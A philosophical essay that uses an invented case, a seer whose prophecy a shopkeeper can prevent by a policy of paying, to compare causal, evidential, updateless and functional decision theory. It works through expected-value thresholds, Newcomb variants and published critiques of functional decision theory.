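# Paying to prevent a self-fulfilling prophecy: updateless decision theory's expected-value argument against causal decision theory

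## The prophecy case and the theories that disagree about it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. One of its longest disputes is about choices that someone has already predicted. Suppose a good predictor has foreseen what an agent will do and has acted on the forecast. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) think this should make no difference to what the agent does now, because the forecast is in the past. Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT), which developed on the online forum LessWrong, think it often should make a difference. The two groups disagree about the following case, constructed for illustration.

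A seer is very good, though not perfect, at predicting how people will react to what she tells them. She is considering announcing to a shopkeeper, "You will lose 100, and you will not then pay 10." She first predicts whether he would pay on hearing this. If she predicts that he would refuse, she makes the announcement in the market square, his creditors panic, and the run on his shop costs him 100. If she predicts that he would pay, she keeps quiet and he loses nothing. If he does pay the 10, the money is burned. Paying recovers none of the 100, nobody else learns of it, and he will never face a seer again. Now that he has heard the prophecy, should he pay?

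He loses 100 if he refuses and 110 if he pays. A payer is someone whose policy is to pay on hearing the prophecy, and a refuser is someone whose policy is not to pay.

The prophecy is self-fulfilling in roughly the sense used in LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling Refuting Prophecies*, where making a prophecy makes it more likely to come true. Strictly, this applies only to the part about the 100, which the shopkeeper loses because the seer said he would. The part about his not paying is an ordinary prediction about his character, and hearing it need not make him more or less likely to pay. But the seer will not announce the loss without also announcing the refusal, and she announces only what she expects to be true. She therefore won't make the prophecy to someone she expects to pay, which gives the shopkeeper some influence over whether he hears it.

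So a policy of paying prevents the prophecy, although no actual payment does, because the run on the shop has happened by the time anyone could burn the 10. The seer stays quiet because, when she thinks about the shopkeeper, it is already true that he would pay if she spoke. Most shopkeepers who would pay never have to. The only ones who do are those she misjudged, and the case needs her to misjudge a few, since an infallible seer would never give the prophecy to someone who would pay. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* allows for the same kind of error in a blackmail example, so that even an agent who would defy the blackmailer can be blackmailed.

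The announcement also doesn't remove the shopkeeper's choice. *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds* makes this point about a similar oracle, whose prediction has to be true in the world where the oracle delivers it but need not be true in worlds where the agent acts differently.

### Four ways to evaluate the payment

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Disutility is utility with the sign reversed, so a loss of 100 has a disutility of 100. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-five chance of losing 100, with no loss otherwise, has an expected utility of −20.

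An agent can evaluate either an act or a policy in this way. Burning the 10 now is an act, while a policy is a rule for what to do given each possible observation. The agent can use either its prior or its posterior probabilities. The shopkeeper's prior is the probabilities he holds before he takes an observation into account, when he still thinks the seer may stay silent. His posterior is the probabilities he holds afterwards, when he knows that she has spoken and that the 100 is gone.

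Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared core of the competing theories as one formula. An agent who has observed $x$ should choose the act $a$ that maximises

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

Here $U(o_j)$ is the utility of outcome $o_j$, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did $a$, this outcome would follow". The theories disagree about how to read the arrow and what to do with $x$.

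Under **causal decision theory**, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given what the agent now knows. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes it as the academic standard. To evaluate an act, the agent imagines doing it, changes whatever the act would cause, and holds everything else fixed. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the agent compares values of $\mathbb{E}[V \mid do(a), x]$, where $V$ is the utility the agent ends up with and "do" marks an intervention from outside. For the shopkeeper who has heard the prophecy, paying has an expected utility of −110 and refusing has one of −100, so he refuses.

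**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** recommends the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on doing it and on what the agent now knows. The agent compares values of $\mathbb{E}[V \mid a, x]$ and chooses the act that would be the best news. Once the shopkeeper has heard the prophecy, learning that he pays would tell him only that he loses another 10, so he refuses under EDT too.

That agreement between CDT and EDT depends on the loss being certain. Yudkowsky and Soares describe XOR blackmail, a case in which a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites.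 A CDT agent keeps the money, because paying has no effect on the termites. Paying would give the shopkeeper no such evidence of avoiding a loss, since the run on his shop has already taken place. An infallible seer would cause a different difficulty for EDT, because hearing the prophecy and then paying would have probability zero, and an agent cannot condition on an event of probability zero.

An agent following **updateless decision theory** carries out the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior, whatever it has since observed. It finds the policy $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi]$, without conditioning on its observation $x$, and then does what $\pi$ prescribes for $x$. The shopkeeper compares the policies of paying and refusing as they looked before the seer decided anything. Payers seldom hear the prophecy and refusers nearly always do, so paying has the higher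 expected utility, and he burns the 10 even though he knows he is one of the unlucky payers.

CDT and EDT in their usual forms are, by contrast, updateful, because the agent evaluates acts by the posterior, in which the mornings when the seer stayed silent have probability zero. An updateless agent still uses evidence, since its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Wei Dai, who invented the theory, shows this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more accurate it is. The best policy, chosen before any draw, is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is the same figure an agent who updated after every draw would give.

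Dai posted that proposal in 2009 to try to combine ideas then under discussion on the forum, and the name came later. He posed the question for an artificial agent, a program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The program works out what would follow if it returned one output rather than another on that input, wherever something runs or predicts the program.

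In Dai's original version, the agent chose its output for each input separately, which he later found to be a flaw. LessWrong's entry on the theory illustrates the flaw with a coin flip. An agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. If it chooses each answer separately, it can end up asking for $10 because it expects that it would have asked for $10 after the other result too. An agent that chooses a whole policy asks for $20 however the coin lands. In the prophecy case, the shopkeeper has a decision to make after only one possible observation, so both versions of the theory lead him to pay.

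*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the two steps that take an agent from CDT to this kind of behaviour. The agent has to choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it has to stop conditioning on what it has observed. Neither step is enough alone. If the shopkeeper compares rules but still takes the prophecy as given, he loses the 100 under either rule. If he sets the prophecy aside but weighs only the causal effects of burning 10, he finds that burning it improves nothing.

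An agent following **functional decision theory (FDT)** chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or simulated. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them, and it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. If the seer works by simulating the shopkeeper, his reasoning on hearing the prophecy has already run once in her head. Under FDT, he asks what would follow if that reasoning ended in "pay". She would most likely have said nothing, so he pays.

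The verdict depends on how the seer makes her prediction. Suppose she ignores his reasoning and goes by the fact that left-handed shopkeepers in the town have mostly refused. Being left-handed does not depend on what his decision procedure outputs, so an FDT agent treats the link as a mere correlation and keeps the 10. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out which things depend on a decision procedure in the required sense, and their formula takes a map of those dependencies as given.

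FDT and UDT are closely related. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats FDT as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causality, while LessWrong's entry describes UDT as reasoning about consequences the way EDT does.

### Newcomb's problem with the lid off

Most of the debate about these theories uses a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and can take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both.

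The agent's expected winnings are $990,000 given that it takes only box B and $11,000 given that it takes both boxes. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B, as do UDT and FDT agents. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change whether the money is in box B, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. CDT agents therefore take both, and since the predictor usually foresees this, most leave with $1,000.

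In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, box B is transparent as well. The predictor fills it only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes, because an agent who sees a full box B gets $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking only box B, and neither choice gives further evidence about what box B contains. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000. If the agent's procedure outputs "one box" on seeing two full boxes, the expected winnings are about $990,000. If it outputs "both", they are $11,000, because the agent would rarely see a full box B.

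In the prophecy case, as in Drescher's version, the agent learns the result of the prediction before acting and cannot change it, and the prediction was about what the agent would do on learning that result. The cases differ in whether the result is good news. Drescher's agent gives up $1,000 while looking at proof that the policy has paid off, whereas the shopkeeper has to give up 10 just after learning that the policy has failed for him.

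Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* uses a bad-news version that comes closer to the prophecy case. The agent sees that the large box is empty and can take or leave the small one. CDT and EDT agents take it, since some money is better than none. A UDT agent leaves it, because the predictor fills the large box for agents who would leave the small one even if they saw the large one empty. The empty box corresponds to the prophecy and the small box to the 10, except that the empty box withholds a gain while the prophecy inflicts a loss.

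The prophecy case matches Demski's box case only if the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the box empty. One reader of Demski's essay objected that an agent who sees the empty box should obviously take everything, assuming that the predictor had considered only what the agent would do on seeing the box full. The objection is right on that assumption, because being willing to walk away from an empty box would gain the agent nothing. The seer, however, considers what the shopkeeper would do on hearing the same prophecy he actually hears.

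Another similar published case is Bomb*, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* adapts from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover the living room in glitter. The left-hand box holds a live bomb if the predictor predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right-hand box, and is otherwise empty. The agent sees a bomb. FDT implies taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because agents disposed to do that almost always find the left-hand box empty and avoid even the glitter. The shopkeeper's 10 is a much smaller loss from the same kind of policy, which makes it easier to judge the reasoning separately from the outcome.

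Causal decision theorists think the reasoning fails even at a lower price. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, calls FDT's recommendations "insane" both in transparent Newcomb and in a blackmail case where giving in costs only $1. He points out that someone who is being blackmailed cannot choose never to have been blackmailed. He grants that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from premises the other would accept.

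### When the payment works

The theories agree that it is worth spending 10 to save 100. Consider a different case, in which the seer warns of every loss she foresees, whatever she thinks the hearer will do about it. The loss would come from burglars, and 10 hires a watchman who will stop them. The shopkeeper loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he refuses. A CDT agent pays because paying causes the better outcome, and an EDT agent pays because it is the better news. UDT also recommends paying, because warnings come equally often to payers and refusers, and the paying policy costs less each time one comes. FDT gives the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT always agree when everything that correlates with an act does so because the act causes it.

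The warning in this control case must not depend on a prediction of the hearer's response, or the theories can disagree even though paying works. Soares and Fallenstein call one such example Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher who can perfectly predict an artificial trading agent has written a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it wires him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying prevents the larger loss, so a CDT agent pays. But the researcher never releases the virus against an agent he expects to refuse.

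## The expected-value calculation and the argument built on it

Unlike hiring the watchman, burning 10 saves the shopkeeper nothing, so the whole value of a policy of paying comes from the occasions when he never hears the prophecy. Suppose the seer is right 99% of the time, about payers and refusers alike. A payer hears the prophecy only if she misjudges him, which has a 1% chance, and he then loses 110. A refuser hears it unless she misjudges him, so he has a 99% chance of losing 100. Their expected losses are

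$$\text{payer: } 0.01 \times 110 = 1.1 \qquad\qquad \text{refuser: } 0.99 \times 100 = 99$$

The policy of paying is better by 97.9, nearly the whole harm. We can see the same result in frequencies by imagining 100,000 payers and 100,000 refusers, each of whom the seer considers once.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who hear the prophecy | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Loss to each person who hears it | 110 | 100 |
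| Number who hear nothing and lose nothing | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Total loss | 110,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Average loss over all 100,000 | 1.1 | 99 |

Only 1,000 payers ever burn their 10, which costs them 10,000 in total. But the payers' shops have 98,000 fewer runs than the refusers' shops, which saves the payers 9,800,000.

The ranking reverses if one counts only the people who hear the prophecy. Among them, refusers lose 100 and payers lose 110, so someone who surveyed only shopkeepers who had suffered a run would conclude that paying is a mistake. People who hear nothing lose nothing. Payers therefore do no better than refusers in either group, but far better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because only 1 of every 100 payers hears the prophecy, compared with 99 of every 100 refusers.

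Philosophers disagree about which average to take in cases like this. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, answer a supposed counterexample to EDT partly by objecting that it averages returns over "an inappropriate population of acts". In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a character named Erica says she isn't irrational just because Fred ended up richer, since he knew his box held the million and she knew hers was empty. But she does hold it against Chloe, who faced the same choice as she did, that Chloe ended up poorer. When Chloe replies that she was merely unlucky, Erica appeals to what each would have made on average over many repetitions.

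In the prophecy case, there are two ways to average over people with equal evidence, and they favor different choices. The people who hear the prophecy all have the same evidence when they decide whether to pay, and among them refusers do better on average. But all 200,000 people had the same evidence about the seer before she decided whether to speak, and payers do better on average across that whole population.

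### How accurate the seer has to be

Let $h$ be the harm and $c$ the payment, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that a payer and a refuser hear the prophecy. Paying is the better policy when

$$a(h + c) < bh$$

or, rearranged, when $ac < (b - a)h$. The left side is now the amount a payer expects to burn. The right side is the difference between the harm a refuser expects from the run and the harm a payer expects from it. With the 99% seer the two sides are 0.1 and 98.

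If the seer is right with the same probability $r$ about both kinds of people, then $a = 1 - r$ and $b = r$. The condition becomes

$$(1 - r)(h + c) < rh \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h + c < r(2h + c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r > \frac{h + c}{2h + c}$$

For a harm of 100 and a payment of 10, the threshold is 110/210, or about 52.4%, so the seer needs to be only slightly more accurate than chance. Solving for $c$ instead gives the largest payment for which the policy is justified at a given accuracy, $h(2r - 1)/(1 - r)$.

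| Seer's accuracy | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss | Payment at which the policies tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| 60% | 44 | 60 | 50 |
| 75% | 27.5 | 75 | 200 |
| 90% | 11 | 90 | 800 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 99 | 9,800 |

(The expected losses are for a payment of 10.)

At the 99% accuracy in the last row, the calculation favours a policy of paying anything up to 9,800 to avoid a harm of 100. Someone with a policy of paying 9,000 has a 1% chance of losing 9,100, an expected loss of 91, which is still less than the refuser's 99. These figures are in units of utility, so they already account for how painful a very large loss would be. If they were sums of money, a shopkeeper who would be ruined by losing 9,000 would need to count that loss as much more than 9,000 in the calculation.

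The seer's accuracy has to hold for payers and refusers separately. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes this a condition of Newcomb's problem, and notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi instead took a predictor's accuracy to be the share of all her predictions that are correct. On Levi's reading, the calculation can fail. Suppose 99% of the town would refuse, and the seer predicts refusal for everyone. She is right 99% of the time, but everyone hears the prophecy, so payers lose 110 and refusers lose 100.

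A single accuracy figure also does not determine whether paying is the better policy when the seer's error rates differ between payers and refusers. Suppose there are equal numbers of each. A seer who speaks to 2% of refusers and 1% of payers is right about only 50.5% of people, which is below the threshold, yet paying is the better policy, with an expected loss of 1.1 against 2 for refusing. A seer who speaks to every refuser and 95% of payers is right about 52.5% of people, just above the threshold, but payers expect to lose 104.5 and refusers 100. Paying is better only if $b/a$, the ratio of a refuser's chance of hearing the prophecy to a payer's, exceeds $1 + c/h$, which is 1.1 in this case.

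Neal also requires that the predictor's accuracy still hold given everything the agent knows about himself. A shopkeeper who knows that seers find him unusually hard to read cannot use 1% and 99% in his own calculation just because those figures are right for the town as a whole. The calculation also assumes that he would not have met some other kind of seer, who might reward people who refuse to pay.

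Newcomb's problem has a similar threshold. An agent who takes only box B expects $R \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars from a predictor of accuracy $R$, and one who takes both boxes expects $1{,}000 + (1 - R) \times 1{,}000{,}000$. Neal calculates that taking one box has the higher expected value once $R$ exceeds 0.5005. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is 0.55. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also reports a threshold of 0.55 in a version where the predictor reads the agent's policy. The learning program tested there consistently found the better policy both above and below that threshold.

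The harm in the prophecy case is also ten times the payment, but the threshold is 52.4% rather than the 55% in Newcomb's problem. The thresholds differ because a one-boxer gives up the small prize every time, whereas an agent who would pay loses the 10 only when the seer misjudges him. For the same reason, a predictor with 99% accuracy could never justify giving up more than $980,000 for the million in Newcomb's problem, while a seer with the same accuracy can justify a payment 98 times as large as the harm.

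A shopkeeper might hope to improve on both policies by tossing a coin when he hears the prophecy. Suppose the seer can read the probability $q$ with which he would pay, and predicts payment with probability $q(2r - 1) + (1 - r)$, the rule that the predictor in the infra-Bayesian experiment follows. His expected loss is then

$$\bigl[r - q(2r - 1)\bigr](h + qc)$$

With the 99% seer and a fair coin, he hears the prophecy half the time and loses 105 on average when he does, so he expects to lose 52.5, much more than if he always paid. Whenever the seer is better than chance, the $q^2$ term in this expression is negative, so the expression is lowest at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$ and randomizing is never the best policy.

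The same method sometimes favours refusing to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a blackmail case in which a program will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she makes this prediction wrongly for 9 in 10,000 refusers, a refuser expects to lose $900, while a payer always loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate is above 1 in 1,000, paying costs less on average, so the agent pays.

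### Two calculations about the same payment

Once the shopkeeper has heard the prophecy, CDT and UDT direct him to different calculations.

| | UDT: policies, before the seer decides | CDT: acts, after the prophecy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the 100 if he pays | 1% | 100% |
| Chance of losing the 100 if he refuses | 99% | 100% |
| Expected loss from paying | 1.1 | 110 |
| Expected loss from refusing | 99 | 100 |
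| Better option | Paying, by 97.9 | Refusing, by 10 |

Both calculations are correct. The right-hand column compares what each act leaves the shopkeeper with now that the 100 is gone, while the left-hand column compares the prospects of each policy before the seer made up her mind. Causal decision theorists and followers of UDT can both accept that payers lose 1.1 on average, and that burning the 10 leaves the shopkeeper 10 poorer than keeping it would. They disagree, in a way more arithmetic will not settle, about which calculation should guide him once he has heard the prophecy and still has the money.

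In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the two calculations can use the same formula. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) writes $p$ for the probability that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. Taking one box is then worth $(1 - p) \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. A CDT agent uses the same $p$ in both expressions, so taking both boxes always has the higher expected value. To calculate how well followers of each theory do, the paper sets $p$ to 0.99 for CDT and 0.01 for EDT, which gives averages of $11,000 and $990,000. For the shopkeeper deciding by CDT after the prophecy, the corresponding probability is 1 in both expressions, because he already knows what the seer predicted.

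### The average-outcome argument

Critics of CDT have long treated averages like these as evidence against it. David Lewis called their challenge "Why ain'cha rich?", and *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out a version due to Ahmed and Price. They argue that taking one box in a Newcomb problem has a higher average return than taking two, and that everyone can see this in advance. CDT therefore commits anyone facing the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

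In the prophecy case, the average-outcome argument has four premises:

1. The agent's policy makes the difference to whether the seer makes the prophecy.
2. Agents who follow CDT are refusers.
3. The comparison of averages is fair.
4. A theory whose followers predictably do worse in a fair problem is irrational.

Therefore, CDT is irrational and agents should abandon it.

Premises 1 and 2 and the calculation together imply that CDT agents expect to lose 99, when they could have expected to lose only 1.1 with another policy. If premise 3 is right, the problem is fair, and if premise 4 is also right, the loss shows that CDT is irrational. The advice to abandon CDT requires one more small step, from the claim that a theory is irrational to the claim that nobody should follow it.

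**Premise 1** is needed because the two averages alone show only that payers hear the prophecy less often. The same two averages could arise if the seer went only by who is left-handed. A left-handed refuser who became a payer would then be just as likely to hear the prophecy as before, and would lose 10 more whenever he heard it.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses this distinction to score decision theories. He complains that writers often rank theories without defining good performance. His measure is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow a given theory. He proves that CDT does at least as well on this measure as any theory that has everyone act alike. The proof assumes that agents' models of the world are correct and that a theory affects their utility only through the acts it leads them to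 choose.

Newcomb's predictor can violate the second condition, because she may respond to the agent's theory before the agent acts. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which following CDT rather than EDT raises the chance that she predicts two-boxing. Sjölander shows that, if she is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT still gives a higher average payoff when $\Delta$ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual prizes, that ratio is one in a thousand.

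The corresponding quantity in the prophecy case is how much being a refuser rather than a payer raises the chance of hearing the prophecy. If premise 1 is true and the policy accounts for the whole gap between 1% and 99%, the rise is 98 percentage points. When payers have a 1% chance of hearing the prophecy, paying gives the better average if the rise is more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the seer would have made the same prediction whatever the shopkeeper's policy, the rise is zero and refusing gives the better average.

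**Premise 2** follows from CDT's calculation after the prophecy, provided nothing has already bound the agent to pay. The seer can do the same calculation, so she can easily tell that a CDT agent would refuse.

**Premise 3** relies on Yudkowsky and Soares's informal idea of fairness. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They contrast this with a predictor who scans someone's brain and punishes him for following CDT. The seer considers only whether the shopkeeper would pay. If he would pay out of superstition or because he misunderstood the prophecy, she treats him exactly as she would a follower of UDT.

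**Premise 4** connects doing badly with choosing badly. Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by the utility an agent would get on average if it faced the same problem repeatedly. The shopkeeper will meet a seer only once, so for him the repetitions are imaginary. "Predictably" means that anyone who knows the set-up, including the CDT agent, can work out in advance that the CDT agent will do worse on average.

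The premise is a reason to reject theories that do worse, but it doesn't imply that every theory that does better is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares invent an "alphabetical decision theory", in which an agent picks whichever act comes first alphabetically. Since "pay" comes before "refuse", its followers also pay and expect to lose only 1.1.

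## Whether a policy can affect a prediction already made

By the time the shopkeeper hears the prophecy, the seer has already made her prediction about him. Yet under premise 1, whether she speaks depends on his policy. This dependence can be understood in three ways: his policy may have caused her prediction, it may be a sign of her prediction, or a single procedure may produce both.

The causal reading is the least contentious, because a causal decision theorist can accept it. Suppose the shopkeeper has refused to pay for years, and the seer spoke because of what she saw when she watched him haggle. If he had become a payer last spring, she would have seen something different and kept quiet. But a policy can cause a prediction only if it existed before the prediction, so resolving to pay once the run has begun is too late. On this reading, premise 1 applies only to the character he already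 had when he came to the market square, and not to anything he can still decide.

On the evidential reading, the policy only has to be evidence about whether a prophecy was made. Anyone who learns that a shopkeeper is a payer should think he has probably not heard a prophecy, whatever explains the connection. The quantity a UDT agent maximises, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi]$, is naturally read this way. But a choice can be evidence of a good outcome and do nothing to bring it about. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them cancer. People who abstain get cancer less often, but giving up smoking does not remove the lesion. An agent that wants to smoke in that problem and pay in the prophecy case has to distinguish the two correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares think it can, because the seer has a model of the agent's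 reasoning, while the lesion involves no such model.

### Setting the output of a function

They call this third relation subjunctive dependence. Two processes that compute the same function, like their pair of calculators, subjunctively depend on that function wherever and whenever they run. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that implementations of the same function have identical results, even in counterfactual scenarios, for logical rather than causal reasons.

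An FDT agent uses the relation as follows, here with the shopkeeper's numbers.

1. His model of the world includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions as well as for ordinary events. One of them, $F(\text{prophecy})$, stands for what his own decision procedure returns when its input is that he has heard the prophecy. He can name this output before he knows its value, just as he can write "6288 + 1048" before adding.
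2. He works out what depends on that variable. The seer's prediction does, because she made it by running his procedure in her head. So does what he does with the 10 if she speaks.
3. He sets the variable to "pay" and leaves alone everything that does not depend on it. The seer now has a 1% chance of speaking, and his expected loss is 1.1.
4. He sets it to "refuse". She has a 99% chance of speaking, and his expected loss is 99.
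5. His procedure returns "pay".

The difference from CDT shows up in where the prophecy appears in the two formulas:

$$\text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(\text{Act} = \text{pay}),\, \text{prophecy}] \qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(F(\text{prophecy}) = \text{pay})]$$

The CDT formula conditions on the prophecy as a known fact. In the FDT formula, the prophecy is only the input to the shopkeeper's decision function. It determines which output he is setting but leaves open whether he really hears the prophecy. He therefore calculates an expected loss of 1.1 even though his creditors are already at the door.

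### Supposing that mathematics were different

Steps 3 and 4 cannot both describe something possible. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the shopkeeper's procedure returns "pay", supposing that it returns "refuse" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

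They considered avoiding this problem by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function. But the seer predicts the function the shopkeeper actually has, so he would have to imagine her predicting that function as though it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the original problem. Their defence is that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false. This helps while the shopkeeper is still deliberating and does not know which output is impossible. It helps less once he has finished, or when someone who already knows what he chose judges the choice from outside.

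Schwarz's 2018 review of the theory objects to supposing a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the shopkeeper's procedure returned the wrong answer, the seer would both speak and keep quiet. Schwarz also argues that the supposition conflicts with the laws of probability, because an agent making it presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which rule out what it is supposing. Yudkowsky and Soares then can't use a theorem they rely on to derive expected utility maximisation from constraints on preference, since the theorem assumes that degrees of belief obey those laws.

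The third worry is about what to hold fixed, since a claim about what a function returns is not tied to one time or place. If the shopkeeper supposes that his procedure leads him to refuse when he hears the prophecy, should he also suppose that it leads him to refuse to hire the watchman who would stop the burglars? If so, he may end up paying the seer's 10 because the same disposition benefits him elsewhere.

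In Schwarz's Procreation case, the supposition extends even further, to a choice made before the agent was born. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would quite possibly not exist, so under FDT he should have them. His own policy could not have caused his father's choice. The logical reading therefore covers much more than the ordinary idea that a predictor responds to a person's character.

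In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) tries taking literally the supposition that a sum comes out differently. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, the nearest world where this happens may contain no atoms and nothing of value. That is clearly not the world an FDT agent should compare with ours.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT is no better off. They argue that in a deterministic world, a CDT agent imagines its body doing something other than what its decision function returns, which is just as impossible. Schwarz denies this, arguing that someone who considers taking one box imagines his decision function returning "one box", and that most formulations of CDT don't require him to imagine his act differing from that output. I think Schwarz is right that the two theories differ here, since a causal theorist can let the agent's function vary along with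 the act and hold only the seer's prediction fixed.

Schwarz also suggests a repair, in which the agent supposes "I am the kind of agent who pays in this situation". This is true of some people and false of others, and it contradicts no mathematics. The expected-value calculation needs only this supposition, because it compares payers with refusers. But the repair gives up what was distinctive about the logical reading. The shopkeeper is again treating his character as a cause of the prediction if he asks what would have happened had he been that kind of agent, or as a sign of the prediction if he asks what is likely given that he is.

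### Whether two processes run the same procedure

Even if the problem of counterpossibles were solved, an FDT agent would still have to know whether the seer ran the agent's procedure or merely one that gives the same outputs. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Nothing inside the machine determines whether it computes the sum and then returns the negative, or runs the same algorithm as ours in a notation where a minus sign means that a number is positive.

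Whether the seer's train of thought was the shopkeeper's procedure likewise depends on how one interprets her thoughts. On MacAskill's view, whether he should pay then depends on that interpretation too. A more permissive account of computation creates a different problem. If any suitable mapping between physical and computational states is enough, then very many processes run very many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the shopkeeper's procedure, and he would have to imagine that part of the economy changing too.

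MacAskill adds that a predictor can be accurate without running anything like the agent's algorithm. A seer who relies on gossip about how the shopkeeper treated his last three creditors could also be right 99% of the time. On the most natural interpretation, an FDT agent would treat that correlation like the one with left-handedness and refuse to pay her. So FDT could give the expected-value calculation no weight even if its frequencies were correct.

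The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT gives no answer in nearly every case, since almost no predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. He sees no way to say what the seer's slightly different procedure would return if the shopkeeper's procedure returned something it cannot return. Asking instead what the shopkeeper should expect on learning that his procedure returns "pay" turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, and again counts the lesion as a reason not to smoke. Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not help, because one can add an algorithm that checks for the lesion and then damages the smoker's health.

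The best example from Bentham's Bulldog is a pair of predictors for Newcomb's problem. One looks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes. The other simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy and is wrong about exactly the people whose gene and choice don't match, so the two always make the same prediction. Yet an FDT agent takes both boxes when the gene-reader fills them and only one when the simulator does. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the difference between the predictors obviously cannot matter. He imagines both predictors sending a signal, with the box filled according to whichever arrives first, and asks whether the agent should really care which one that was.

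I find this less decisive than he does, because "always" is ambiguous. Two predictors that agree about everyone as they actually are could still disagree about someone who changed. Suppose a carrier of the gene had trained himself years ago to take one box. A prediction based on the simulation would reflect his training, but one based on the gene would not. Even a CDT agent should care about that difference when deciding, well in advance, what sort of person to become. If instead the predictors would agree however anyone changed, then the gene varies with people's policies, and it is no longer clear why an FDT agent should ignore it. The example does show that a seer's actual track record, however long, cannot establish premise 1 on the logical reading unless one also knows how she makes her predictions.

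Stuart Armstrong replied in July 2026 with what he calls a pragmatic version of FDT. He concedes that the theory as stated relies on counterpossibles and an undefined notion of sameness, and he tries to avoid both. His agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for correspondences between its own decision process and parts of the world, using the ordinary methods engineers use to judge whether two programs do the same job, such as comparing code or searching for an input on which they differ. For each possible correspondence, it finds the rule of behaviour that would be best if adopting the rule also determined what the corresponding process does, and it discounts the benefit by the chance that the correspondence is not real. If none of these rules beats CDT's recommendation, the agent follows CDT.

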